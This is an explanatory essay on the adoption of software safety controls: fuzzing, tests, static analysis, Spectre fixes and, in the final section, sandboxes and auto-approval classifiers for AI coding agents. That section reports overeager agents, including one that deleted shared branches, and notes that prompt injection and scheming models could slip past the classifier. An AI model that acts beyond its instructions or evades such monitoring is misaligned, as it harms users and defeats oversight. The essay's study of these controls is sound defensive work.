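The main shortage is now of people with time to check and fix what the tools find. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In February 2026 he stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports after receiving many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. According to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the reports were mostly good by October but still arrived in large numbers. Each took hours or days to assess, and few included a fix.

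Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the same bottleneck. The company's models had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months, but people had been able to review only about 6,000. Its new scanning service is free, a subsidy like Google's. GitHub and Microsoft tried filtering the results first. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) report reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

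Fuzzing has an advantage here because each report normally comes with an input that makes the program fail. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, claim a false positive rate close to zero for OSS-Fuzz. That seems optimistic, since 13% of the bugs in Ding and Le Goues's study were hard to reproduce. In July 2026 Google began attaching AI-written patches to some reports of memory flaws in C and C++ projects. Google tests every patch and has engineers review them during the trial period, and projects can opt out. A working patch may give a volunteer with a few free hours a week a better reason to keep fuzzing than a longer list of bugs would.

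## Automated tests and code checkers in daily programming

Most software testing uses chosen inputs rather than the random ones used in fuzzing. Programmers write automated tests, which are short programs that run part of the software on these inputs and compare the results with the right answers. They also use static analysis, in which a tool looks for mistakes in the code without running it. Both methods mainly catch ordinary bugs but sometimes catch dangerous ones, so as safety controls they have a large co-benefit. Developers still ignored many static analysis warnings until companies made them easy to act on. Keeping false alarms low also limited which serious flaws the tools could find.

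### How tests and code checkers work

Suppose an online shop accepts discount codes. A programmer might write a test that applies a 10% discount to a $50 order and checks that the total is $45. A computer can repeat the test after every change to the code, so the team finds out within minutes if someone breaks the discount feature. But the test covers only the case the programmer thought of. It would still pass if the shop also accepted a 110% discount, which would let a thief get the goods and $5.

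Static analysis can find faults that no test has triggered. In 2014 a bug in Apple's encryption software made it accept invalid security certificates, which browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. The faulty lines looked roughly like this:

```
if (err != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
```

The *if* controls only the first *goto fail*, so the second always runs and skips the remaining checks, which created a serious security flaw. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) points out that Google's checker would have caught the mistake because it enforces a simple layout rule that requires braces around the instructions that follow an *if*.

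### Google's testing campaign

From about 2005, a group of Google engineers called the Testing Grouplet spent their spare time persuading colleagues to test their own code. Google had ten developers for every tester, and its code was growing exponentially. According to CMCrossroads' *Testing on the Toilet*, a summary of a talk about the campaign, the volunteers' weekly beer parties were fun but inefficient. Classes for new engineers, talks by well-known experts and yearly "Fixit" days worked better. The volunteers caught engineers' attention best with flyers about testing that they put up in restrooms, a series also called *Testing on the Toilet*.

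The flyers gave advice on everyday programming, such as how to avoid tests that fail whenever someone edits the code. They later covered ways to prevent security bugs, according to the Google Testing Blog (2015). Engineers who read them for help with ordinary work therefore also learned about security.

The volunteers also ran a five-level certification scheme, Test Certified. At the fourth level, a team's tests had to run at least 40% of its code. The fifth raised this to 60% and required a new test with every significant bug fix. Teams relied on a shared tool that automatically built their software and ran the tests. According to *The Chris/Jay Continuous Build* (Bland, 2012), two engineers had written it as a single script before August 2005, and developers and testers across the company extended it.

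Most Google projects in the scheme stopped advancing after the third level, according to a summary on the programming site BestHub. Teams lost motivation after earning a level, and some slipped back. Google eventually replaced the scheme with an automatic daily check of each project's health, partly because teams were already in the habit of testing. By 2018, nearly all of Google's code had tests.

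The volunteers made the co-benefit central to their case, promoting testing as a way to deliver good software on time. But bugs had already taken up developers' time before the campaign. The volunteers also provided training, recognition and tools that made tests easier to run. Because they used these methods together, it is impossible to tell from Google's experience which one mattered most.

### The cost of writing tests first

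Some programmers use test-driven development, in which they write a test for a feature before the feature exists, then write enough code to pass it. *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development* (Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues, 2008) compared four teams that worked this way, one at IBM and three at Microsoft, each with a team that did not. The two teams in each pair worked on the same product, used the same programming languages and had the same higher-level manager, according to InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009). None of the teams knew that researchers would study their work.

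Kelly's *Study on benefits of TDD* reproduces figures showing that the test-first teams had fewer pre-release defects for the amount of code they wrote: 39% fewer at IBM, and 62%, 76% and 91% fewer in Microsoft's Windows, MSN and Visual Studio teams. The teams also took 15% to 35% longer to develop their software.

In *Measuring TDD Effectiveness*, Heath imagines a team that works for 100 days and produces 100 defects. On that assumption, writing tests first would have taken the IBM team another 15 to 20 days and prevented 39 defects. It would have saved time overall if each of those defects would otherwise have taken more than about half a day to deal with.

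The study did not assign teams at random, so the test-first teams may have been more skilled or careful from the start. The totals also don't show how many of the avoided defects were security flaws. But if the gains were anywhere near this large, many teams had a good reason to adopt the practice. Yet the study's abstract, reproduced in Aranda (2012), *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, said that programmers had used it only sporadically for decades. One likely reason is that the benefit of avoiding bugs, like that of avoiding disasters in Rogers's preventive innovations, is delayed and hard to see, so even a large co-benefit may do little for adoption.

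### When developers see a warning

Facebook found that developers responded very differently to the same checker depending on when they saw its warnings. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes Infer, a tool that looks for errors such as those that crash mobile apps. At first, Facebook ran Infer every night on all its Android code. The Infer team chose 20 to 30 warnings and assigned them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20% were false alarms.

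Facebook then moved Infer into code review, where colleagues read a proposed change before it joins the main code. Infer posted its warnings as comments on the change, usually within 15 to 20 minutes. Developers fixed more than 70% of the reported problems. They explained that the nightly warnings had forced them to stop what they were doing and think about a different problem, often in code they had not written. During code review, they were already thinking about the code that Infer had flagged.

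Some of the increase at Facebook may have come from showing developers different bugs. The tool had the same false positive rate in both cases, but the nightly run covered old code, while the comments usually covered only problems that the new change introduced. Old bugs may be less important, because people have already tested and used the software that contains them. In a Google survey, developers judged that 74% of the problems a checker found while they were building new code were real, compared with 21% of those it found in existing code.

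### Google's limit on unhelpful warnings

From 2006, Google tried three times to bring FindBugs, a checker for the Java language, into its developers' routine. The first attempt was a dashboard that few people visited. In the second, staff filed bug reports for the most important warnings, and in May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. The third attempt showed the warnings during code review. The timing was good, but developers lost confidence in the warnings because too many were not worth acting on.

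In code review, Google's later system, Tricorder, allows up to 10% of a check's warnings to be "effective false positives". Sadowski and colleagues count a warning as one if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning is correct. Developers can click "Not useful" on a warning, and reviewers can click "Please fix". If the "Not useful" clicks exceed the limit, the Tricorder team switches the check off until its author improves it. One of the researchers chose the 10% figure somewhat arbitrarily, but it turned out to suit developers.

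In early 2018, reviewers using Tricorder, Google's static analysis platform, clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, while the platform received about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day. Managers generally did not require engineers to use static analysis, so these clicks are good evidence that people act on warnings that help them with ordinary work. But Google also turned the warnings on by default, because most developers would not go out of their way to look for them.

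The 10% limit is based on whether developers find a warning useful, and they may dismiss one that is correct or points to a dangerous flaw. One check correctly warned about a text-formatting mistake, but about once a week a developer reported the warning as wrong until the team reworded it. A check that finds one catastrophic flaw among many false alarms would exceed the limit even with better wording, and so would be kept out of code review.

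The choice of checks also favours everyday problems. Engineers outside the Tricorder team had contributed 125 of its 146 analysers by January 2018. They often wrote a check after debugging their own faulty code, so Sadowski and colleagues describe new checks as "biased toward those that save developer time". For some security and privacy problems, Google shows the results only to the specialist teams that examine them.

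Facebook does something similar with Zoncolan, a security checker for its web code. Developers see the most reliable warnings directly, and less certain ones go to a security engineer on duty. Security staff can also search a full list of warnings, including the least reliable. In six months, Facebook stopped 211 severe flaws in new changes and found another 122, more than a third of the total, through the full list. Facebook accepts more false alarms for security than for app crashes, and it can do so because it pays people to sort through them. A small company without security staff would have more trouble using the same list.

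### What predicts the use of security tools

Developers' working environment seems to predict whether they use security tools better than their concern about security does. *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, 2015) surveyed developers from 14 companies and five mailing lists. Respondents said how often they used security tools and rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The table shows how the odds of using the tools changed with each extra point of agreement. The last column applies that change to a developer who starts with a 50% chance of using them.

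| Statement, shortened | Odds multiplied by | New chance of use |
|---|---|---|
| I have seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 | 82% |
| My superiors expect me to use them | 4.37 | 81% |
| They make, or would make, my job easier | 3.62 | 78% |
| Security is very important for my software | 1.49 | 60% |

The researchers then combined all 39 statements in one statistical model. Seeing others use the tools and expecting the tools to make work easier remained strong predictors. None of the three statements about how much harm insecure software would do or how important security was stayed in the model.

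These results fit the co-benefit explanation but do not establish causation. Developers who already use a tool have more chances to see colleagues using it and to learn that it saves time. The sample was also unusual because the first round reached few users of security tools, so the researchers recruited more through mailing lists for such users and offered $15 gift cards. They discarded 313 of the 374 new responses because these were completed in under five minutes, often apparently by a computer program. The strong result for superiors' expectations also suggests that company policy can matter as much as a tool's usefulness.

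### Why checkers missed Heartbleed

Coverity made a popular commercial code checker and scanned open-source projects for free. Its scans of OpenSSL missed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read a server's memory. After researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2014, Coverity's engineers tried different settings, but the checker still missed it.

Two lines of OpenSSL's code show the problem:

```
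n2s(p, payload);
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);
```

The first line reads the length that the sender claims for a message, and the second copies that many bytes into the reply. The program never checked that the message was that long.

A checker can look for such mistakes with taint analysis, which marks data from outsiders as "tainted", follows it through the program, and warns if it reaches a risky operation without a proper check. In Heartbleed, the risky operation was easy to find because it was an ordinary call to *memcpy* (Lippert, 2014, *Heartbleed and static analysis*). The hard part was recognising that the length had come from an outsider, because the data took a complicated route through the program.

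Coverity could have tried to follow more of these routes, but it might have produced many false alarms or run far too slowly. Black Duck's *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis*, Coverity's own account, attributes the miss to the balance the tool had struck between these problems. That trade-off was part of the tool's design, so a cautious customer could not have avoided it by choosing a stricter setting.

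The computer scientist John Regehr pointed out that a checker can trivially catch Heartbleed by flagging every line of code. In *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed*, he argues that it is difficult to find real problems in many different programs without burying them in false alarms. A reader who had worked on another checker, PREfix, replied that 99% of the warnings from its first simple taint analysis were false, but that one of the real bugs was in an important cryptography module. That false-alarm rate would be far over Google's limit for code review.

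GrammaTech had made a similar compromise. Its checker could follow data from network connections, but the company normally left this feature off because it was too slow, according to *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014). The checker found Heartbleed when GrammaTech turned the feature on for the right part of OpenSSL. Wheeler did not count this as a success, since the company already knew where to look. The free tool CQual++ could find the flaw without special settings, but the person who reported this also said it was a bit difficult to run and interpret.

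Ordinary tests were also unlikely to find Heartbleed. Wheeler notes that most developers, including those who write tests first, check what software does with correct input. An attacker sends incorrect input, like the 110% discount in the shop. Measuring how much code the tests run would not have helped either, because the fault was a missing check and a coverage tool measures only code that exists.

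Coverity's engineers found a way to detect the flaw from the first of the two lines, which swaps bytes. Network protocols usually send the larger part of a number first, while most personal computers store the smaller part first. A length of 3 arrives as the bytes 0 and 3, which a personal computer would read as 768 without the swap. Programs seldom swap bytes for other reasons, so the engineers wrote a rule that treats swapped bytes as probably tainted. To limit false alarms, the rule raises an alarm only if the program also combines the bytes into a larger number and uses that number in a risky operation.

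Coverity's new rule found Heartbleed in OpenSSL, along with a handful of other possible problems that the company hoped were false alarms. Coverity later added the rule to its product. The rule shows that a clever check can find more dangerous bugs without raising many false alarms, but Coverity wrote it only after the Heartbleed disaster, when it knew what to look for.

Accidents like Heartbleed may also persuade companies to adopt more security practices. Williams and other researchers tracked the use of 121 such practices at companies with a total of 675,000 developers. They saw little consistent growth across the industry until 2015, the year after Heartbleed, and a strong increase afterwards. Companies may have been reacting to Heartbleed, but better tools and the rise in cybercrime could also explain the increase.

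### Testing code written by AI

AI coding tools let teams change software faster, which gives weak tests more chances to miss bugs. DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, found in 2024 that teams with much higher AI use also had more changes that failed or needed an urgent fix, according to LeadDev's *AI coding made us faster. Why did incidents increase?* (2026). This was a correlation, and coding tools were much less capable then than in late 2026.

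The LeadDev article also cites DORA's finding that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. It adds that failure rates tended to fall at teams that, before adopting AI, already used contract testing, which checks that separate services work together correctly, and released each change to a small share of users first. This is the article's own observation, and it gives no figures or sample. These teams may also have had better engineers or more time, so the evidence that strong testing makes AI-written code safer is still weak.

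A benefit is still plausible, because if the same model writes both the code and the tests, the tests may repeat its mistaken assumptions. LeadDev describes an AI assistant that changed a payment service and put a code meant to prevent duplicate payments in the wrong part of each request. Every test passed because the tests used a stand-in for the payment company's system, but in real use the payments silently failed. A contract test against the real system would have caught the error.

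The article recommends describing what the code should do in two or three sentences before asking a model for anything, and estimates that this takes four minutes. The model then writes tests from that description, followed by code that passes them. This is a form of test-driven development, so AI could remove much of the extra work that made programmers reluctant to write tests first. The description would still need to cover incorrect and hostile input, or the tests could again miss a bug like Heartbleed.

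## Processor fixes for Spectre, which cost speed and found no bugs

On 3 January 2018, security researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design that could let one program read another's data. The fixes slowed many computers. Unlike tests and code checkers, the fixes found no ordinary bugs. Suppliers still shipped them within days. Over the next few years, developers and operators narrowed or removed several of them to regain speed.

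### How processors leak data and what the fixes do

A processor works much faster than memory can deliver data. Suppose a program has to check whether a customer may see a record. While the processor waits for the data it needs, it predicts the result from earlier checks and starts on the next steps, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it fetched may stay in its cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Another program can sometimes use slight differences in timing to work out what the data were.

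The attacker's code has to run on the same machine as the victim's. This is routine in web browsers, which run code from every site a user visits, and in cloud data centres, where customers share servers. A computer that runs only its owner's programs is much less exposed.

Behrens (2022) describes the main fixes in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*. To prevent Meltdown, the kernel (the core of the operating system) hides its memory while a program runs and switches memory maps whenever the program asks it for something. To prevent one form of Spectre, developers replace certain jumps in the code with instructions that stop the processor from running ahead. The kernel also clears the processor's stored predictions when it switches between programs. Browsers add a check before each access to a list so that the processor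 cannot read past the end of the list after a wrong prediction.

### Slowdowns by type of work

Most of the fixes add work each time the computer crosses a security boundary, such as the one between a program and the kernel, so the slowdown depends on how often that happens. Behrens ran the same tests with and without the fixes on eight processors made between 2014 and 2021. *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications* (Simakov, Innus and colleagues, 2018) tested the first patches on scientific programs that run on supercomputers.

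| Type of work | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent requests to the kernel, older Intel processors | Over 30% | Behrens |
| Frequent requests to the kernel, latest Intel processors | Under 3% | Behrens |
| Web programs in the Firefox browser | 15–25% | Behrens |
| Long calculations within one program | Usually within 0.5% | Behrens |
| Scientific program on one computer | 2–3% | Simakov and colleagues |
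| Scientific program across several computers | 5–11% | Simakov and colleagues |

Most measurements in the supercomputer tests barely changed, but a few functions slowed by as much as 74%. Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018) found in *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* that the slowdowns were hard to avoid even on dedicated systems, where security mattered less.

The same fix can be worth installing on one server and not on another, depending on how much it slows each one. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on servers and would lose $20 million if an attacker stole its data. If a fix cuts the servers' output by 20%, the firm needs 25% more of them to do the same work, which costs $250,000 a year. Under the adoption rule, the fix is then worth installing only if it lowers the yearly chance of the theft by more than 1.25 percentage points. If the fix cuts output by 3%, the threshold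 is about 0.15 percentage points.

One fix did have a co-benefit. When Linux switched between programs, it used to delay saving some of the numbers the processor was working on, and another program might have been able to read them. Linux now saves them immediately, which speeds up some work because modern processors have fast instructions for it. Linux used this fix by default on all eight processors that Behrens tested. But for most programs it left off the fix for another flaw, Speculative Store Bypass, which slows programs down considerably. The co-benefit explanation predicts this difference, although developers had another reason to leave that fix off, since Speculative Store Bypass is also difficult to exploit.

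### Fast adoption through defaults

Microsoft learned of the flaws under a confidentiality agreement several months before the public did. The week after the disclosure, it reported in *Understanding the performance impact of Spectre and Meltdown mitigations on Windows Systems* that patches were ready for 41 of its 45 supported editions of Windows. It had also updated every server in Azure, its cloud service, to keep customers' data separate. Linux developers also turned on a set of fixes by default.

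The Windows figures show how fast Microsoft supplied the patches, not how many people installed them. One of the Spectre fixes also needed new microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, which computer manufacturers released on their own schedules. But a few suppliers could protect a very large number of machines without persuading each owner that the fix was worth the lost speed. Most owners will never turn off a fix that is on by default to regain that speed, because they would have to learn about the fix and find the setting.

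The suppliers had their own reasons to act. The flaws were widely publicised, and a cloud company whose servers leaked one customer's data to another could lose both customers. The fixes therefore did not need a side benefit, such as catching ordinary bugs, to spread quickly. Such a benefit may matter more when thousands of separate firms each have to decide whether to adopt a control, as with flight data monitoring or fuzzing.

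Microsoft was more cautious about the extra fixes it offered to companies that ran untrusted code inside a Windows server. It left the choice to them and warned that these fixes caused a larger slowdown, especially in programs that read and write a lot of data. It advised administrators to assess the risk for each server and "balance the security versus performance tradeoff".

### The STIBP reversal

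The first fixes left a gap in Linux. Many processors can run two programs on one core at the same time, which Intel calls hyperthreading. The two programs share stored predictions, so one can influence the other even if the kernel clears the predictions at every switch. A processor setting called STIBP prevents this. According to *Taming STIBP* (Corbet, 2018), Linux developers turned it on for all programs while preparing version 4.20, then added the change to four older versions.

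Users soon reported slowdowns. On 18 November 2018 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained that developers hadn't mentioned the effect on speed when they discussed the change. He put the performance loss at 50% for some work and wanted STIBP off unless users asked for it (Torvalds, 2018). Tim Chen, who was working on a narrower version, had measured a 21% loss on one test. Arjan van de Ven of Intel replied that both Intel and AMD, the other main maker of PC processors, recommended against using STIBP by default.

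Torvalds also argued that the default slowed down the wrong people's computers, because the users who cared most about security had already switched off hyperthreading and gained nothing from STIBP. Jiri Kosina, who had submitted the change, replied that ordinary users were in real danger, because he had seen demonstrations of code in one browser tab attacking private data in another. Those demonstrations did not involve hyperthreading, and Torvalds thought browser makers should deal with the problem. Kosina was willing to accept Chen's narrower version.

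The developers removed the default from three of the four older versions. The fourth kept it only because it no longer received updates. On 28 November, *x86/speculation* (Gleixner, 2018) limited STIBP to programs that requested it. By 1 December, Linux 4.20 included a final version that also covered programs using seccomp, a Linux sandboxing feature that restricts what software can reach. Phoronix's *Reworked STIBP Code Lands In Linux 4.20 To Fix The Performance* reported that performance had returned to an appropriate level. Tom's Hardware's *Preliminary STIBP Fixes Restore Linux 4.20 Performance* noted that an earlier draft was still slower in some tests.

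Less than two weeks after Torvalds complained, the developers weakened the default. Ingo Molnar, another senior developer, announced that anyone who enabled a new fix of this kind would have to report its effect on speed. The developers did not require an estimate of how much risk the fix removed.

### Later removals

One developer in the STIBP discussion, whose team sold appliances (computers built for a particular job), wrote that the team had already disabled all the fixes for this class of flaws. This single example does not show how common the practice was.

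The compromise of 2018 lasted about three years. Arcangeli (2020), in *[PATCH 1/1] x86*, proposed that Linux stop applying STIBP and the Speculative Store Bypass fix automatically to programs using seccomp. Researchers had since found another way to steal data between programs that shared a core, which STIBP did not stop. Arcangeli therefore called the default "window dressing" that slowed programs down. He also said that widely used tools for running containers, which package programs so that many can share a computer, had already opted out.

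He also argued that the default made cloud computing less secure. He said it made customers' systems use a processor control in a way that slowed the whole server, so most cloud companies hid the control from them, which also denied them a different protection that depended on the control and slowed systems less.

Kees Cook, who maintained seccomp, sent the change to Torvalds a year later. Cook (2021), in *[GIT PULL] seccomp updates for v5.16-rc1*, explained that system owners had had enough time to choose suitable protection. But many programs follow the default. According to Behrens, Firefox had received the Speculative Store Bypass fix because it used seccomp. Linux 5.16, released in January 2022, stopped supplying the fix automatically. The Firefox releases available at the time did not request it, so Firefox users on the new kernel lost the protection without deciding to.

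Cascardo (2022), in *NACK*, objected to rushing the change into the long-term versions of Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux. Cascardo worked on the kernel at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, and wanted to know first whether two of its tools for isolating software would still request the protection. Adam (2023), in *backport "x86*, asked developers to add the change to more of the older Linux versions because it had improved the performance of some demanding containers by 30%. Those containers had presumably not opted out, so Arcangeli's point about container tools did not apply everywhere.

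In 2025 Canonical and Intel agreed to remove Spectre protections from Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs use a graphics processor for general calculations. They expected performance to improve by up to 20%. Ubuntu's change record, Aaltonen (2025), in *[ubuntu/questing-proposed] intel-compute-runtime 25.27.34303.9-2 (Accepted)*, confirms that Canonical disabled the protections in August. Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations* notes that the versions Intel distributed already lacked them.

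The 2025 change was narrower than some headlines suggested. Ubuntu kept the fixes in its kernel, and PC Gamer's *Security mitigations in Intel's GPUs rob up to 20% of their compute* explains that the change affected only programs that used two computing interfaces, which games do not use.

### Were the removals sound?

Removing a control can be the right decision if it does more harm than it prevents. Canonical and Intel reasoned that the kernel already dealt with Spectre, so the extra protection in the graphics software no longer justified the lost speed. They kept a warning for people whose modified kernels lacked the fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (Schneier on Security, 2025), arguing that such attacks are hard to carry out and that attackers have much easier methods. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks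 and Defenses* (2018) had similarly concluded that most users faced little risk and that the default fixes were probably sufficient.

This defence is strong for the graphics software and for computers that run only trusted programs. It is weaker for the STIBP default, because browsers routinely run strangers' code. Developers could measure the lost speed in an afternoon, but they had to judge the risk largely from the absence of known attacks, even though copying data may cause no obvious damage. The expected gain in speed probably explains why anyone reviewed the graphics protections. If the protections had not slowed the software, Canonical would have had little reason to remove them, even if they were redundant.

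The risk to other people was also fairly small in many of these cases. An owner who switches off the fixes on a private workstation mostly risks their own data, so their choice may be close to the best one for society. A company that weakened a control against harm to outsiders would face the same pressure to save money but would bear less of the loss if it misjudged the risk.

Engineers also looked for protection that slowed computers less. A talk at the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference, *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, described the slowdown from completely protecting shared servers as unacceptable in realistic use, and proposed a different way to isolate memory. Behrens designed an experimental operating system that removed up to half of the slowdown on older processors. Built-in protection against Meltdown in Intel's newer processors accounts for much of the drop in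 slowdown from over 30% to under 3% in the kernel tests. The slowdown in browsers shrank much less, because even the newest processors that Behrens tested were vulnerable to the attacks that browser fixes guard against.

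## Sandboxes and automatic approval in coding agents

Safety controls on AI coding agents can save users time, whereas the Spectre fixes slowed computers and gave their owners little except protection. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Cursor writes and runs software on a programmer's computer, where it could also delete files or leak passwords. Early versions stopped to ask permission for each risky step. Their developers have since added sandboxes, which enforce limits on the files, networks and programs that software can reach, and AI models that approve or block actions automatically. The main co-benefit of both is that they interrupt the user less often.

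### Approval fatigue

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. This seemed workable because most users were programmers who could understand the commands. Within weeks, though, they were paying less attention. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of requests, and the more requests they saw, the less carefully they checked each one. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

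A high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of requests to run individual actions but rejecting 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. Users evidently read the plans, though some may have rejected a plan just to improve it.

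Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the approval checks or told the tool to stop asking about commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written approval rules that covered a very wide range of commands.

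Some experienced users approved the agent's actions automatically about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often when it went off course. Anthropic doubts that this kind of supervision will remain enough as agents write more complicated commands and work in teams.

### The sandbox's limits

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. By default, commands inside it can read most of the computer but can change files only in the project folder. They can connect only to approved internet addresses, and Claude Code asks the user about new ones. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any program that a command starts.

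Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that each limit depends on the other. An agent under an attacker's control could send private files out if it had no network limit, or tamper with the computer and regain network access if it had no file limit.

Because the sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, the agent can run commands inside it without asking. Anthropic reported that this cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, but it didn't measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented. Its staff also know the product well and may have set up the sandbox better than a typical customer would. Cursor reported that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026).

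Sandboxes also create work for users. Anthropic's user guide, *Sandboxing*, lists common programming tools that do not run inside a sandbox, and users have to grant access to extra folders and websites as needed. The sandbox covers only the commands that the agent runs. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules.

### How auto mode checks an action

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, called the classifier, decides whether to approve the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of the checks. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to repair an online shop's checkout page and then to "clean up old branches", which are separate copies of the code that people make to work on a change.

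The agent starts by searching the shop's files for the fault. Reading and searching are on a fixed list of safe actions because they change nothing. Users can approve other actions in advance, but auto mode ignores any rule that would let the agent run almost anything. The agent then edits the checkout page. Auto mode allows this without a check because the file is in the project folder, where the programmer can review the edit and undo it.

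Everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. The classifier first runs as a fast yes-or-no filter, with instructions to block uncertain cases. It would normally allow the agent to run the shop's tests. If the filter flags an action, such as deleting the old branches, the classifier checks it again, reasoning about what the command would do and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic took the branch example from a real incident, in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server. Auto mode would block that action because the request was vague, the deletion was permanent, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

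The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve a dangerous step. It also does not receive the files and web pages the agent has read. These may contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker has planted to hijack the agent. A separate check scans this material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

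When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. After most false alarms, therefore, the agent makes one extra attempt without interrupting the user.

### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

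| Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (false positives) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (false negatives) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed (false negatives) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only the actions the filter has flagged, so it can release them but cannot catch any that the filter missed. It released about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had stopped. Blocks fell from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions. The filter alone would have missed fewer dangerous actions, but blocking one harmless action in twelve would have brought back many of the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

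The 17% figure rests on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat approval of one action as permission for another. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that "doesn't cost more than it gains".

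Since the launch, Anthropic has made some rules stricter and others looser. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists dozens of actions that later versions block by default, such as disabling a test that guards a security feature. Auto mode used to block every direct change to a project's main shared branch, though many programmers make such changes several times a day. It now allows them but checks for passwords and other sensitive data.

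The payroll software company Gusto found that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of its sessions, and regards this as evidence that auto mode is useful. False alarms alone could produce the same figure. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. To find out, Gusto would have to check whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

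### People and auto mode compared

The people auto mode replaces may miss far more than 17% of dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Having a person review the commands as well would have helped very little, because the testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed.

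The experiment also gives the best evidence of approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. However, they had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

Auto mode also looks safer in records of real use. Anthropic used an AI model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. People who chose auto mode may have used it for less risky work, which could explain part of the gap.

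Neither comparison covers a careful expert who reads every command. Anthropic acknowledges auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such an expert, and still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Honest mistakes and misaligned models

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, follow an attacker's planted instructions, or be misaligned and pursue an aim of its own. The company tuned the classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because its internal testing had produced specific examples of both. These are also the faults customers are most likely to meet in ordinary work.

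A block works regardless of the model's motive. The classifier would have the same grounds for stopping a misaligned model from destroying a company's backups as for stopping an overeager one, so customers who want fewer accidents also pay for some protection against misalignment.

The error rates for overeager actions do not show how well auto mode protects against a misaligned model, which might choose actions that look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, should not count as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. They recommend additional monitoring, such as checking the model's written reasoning. Anthropic likewise regards the classifier and reasoning monitoring as complementary. The classifier may block an action by a model that conceals its reasoning, and monitoring may reveal the intentions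 of a model whose actions look harmless.

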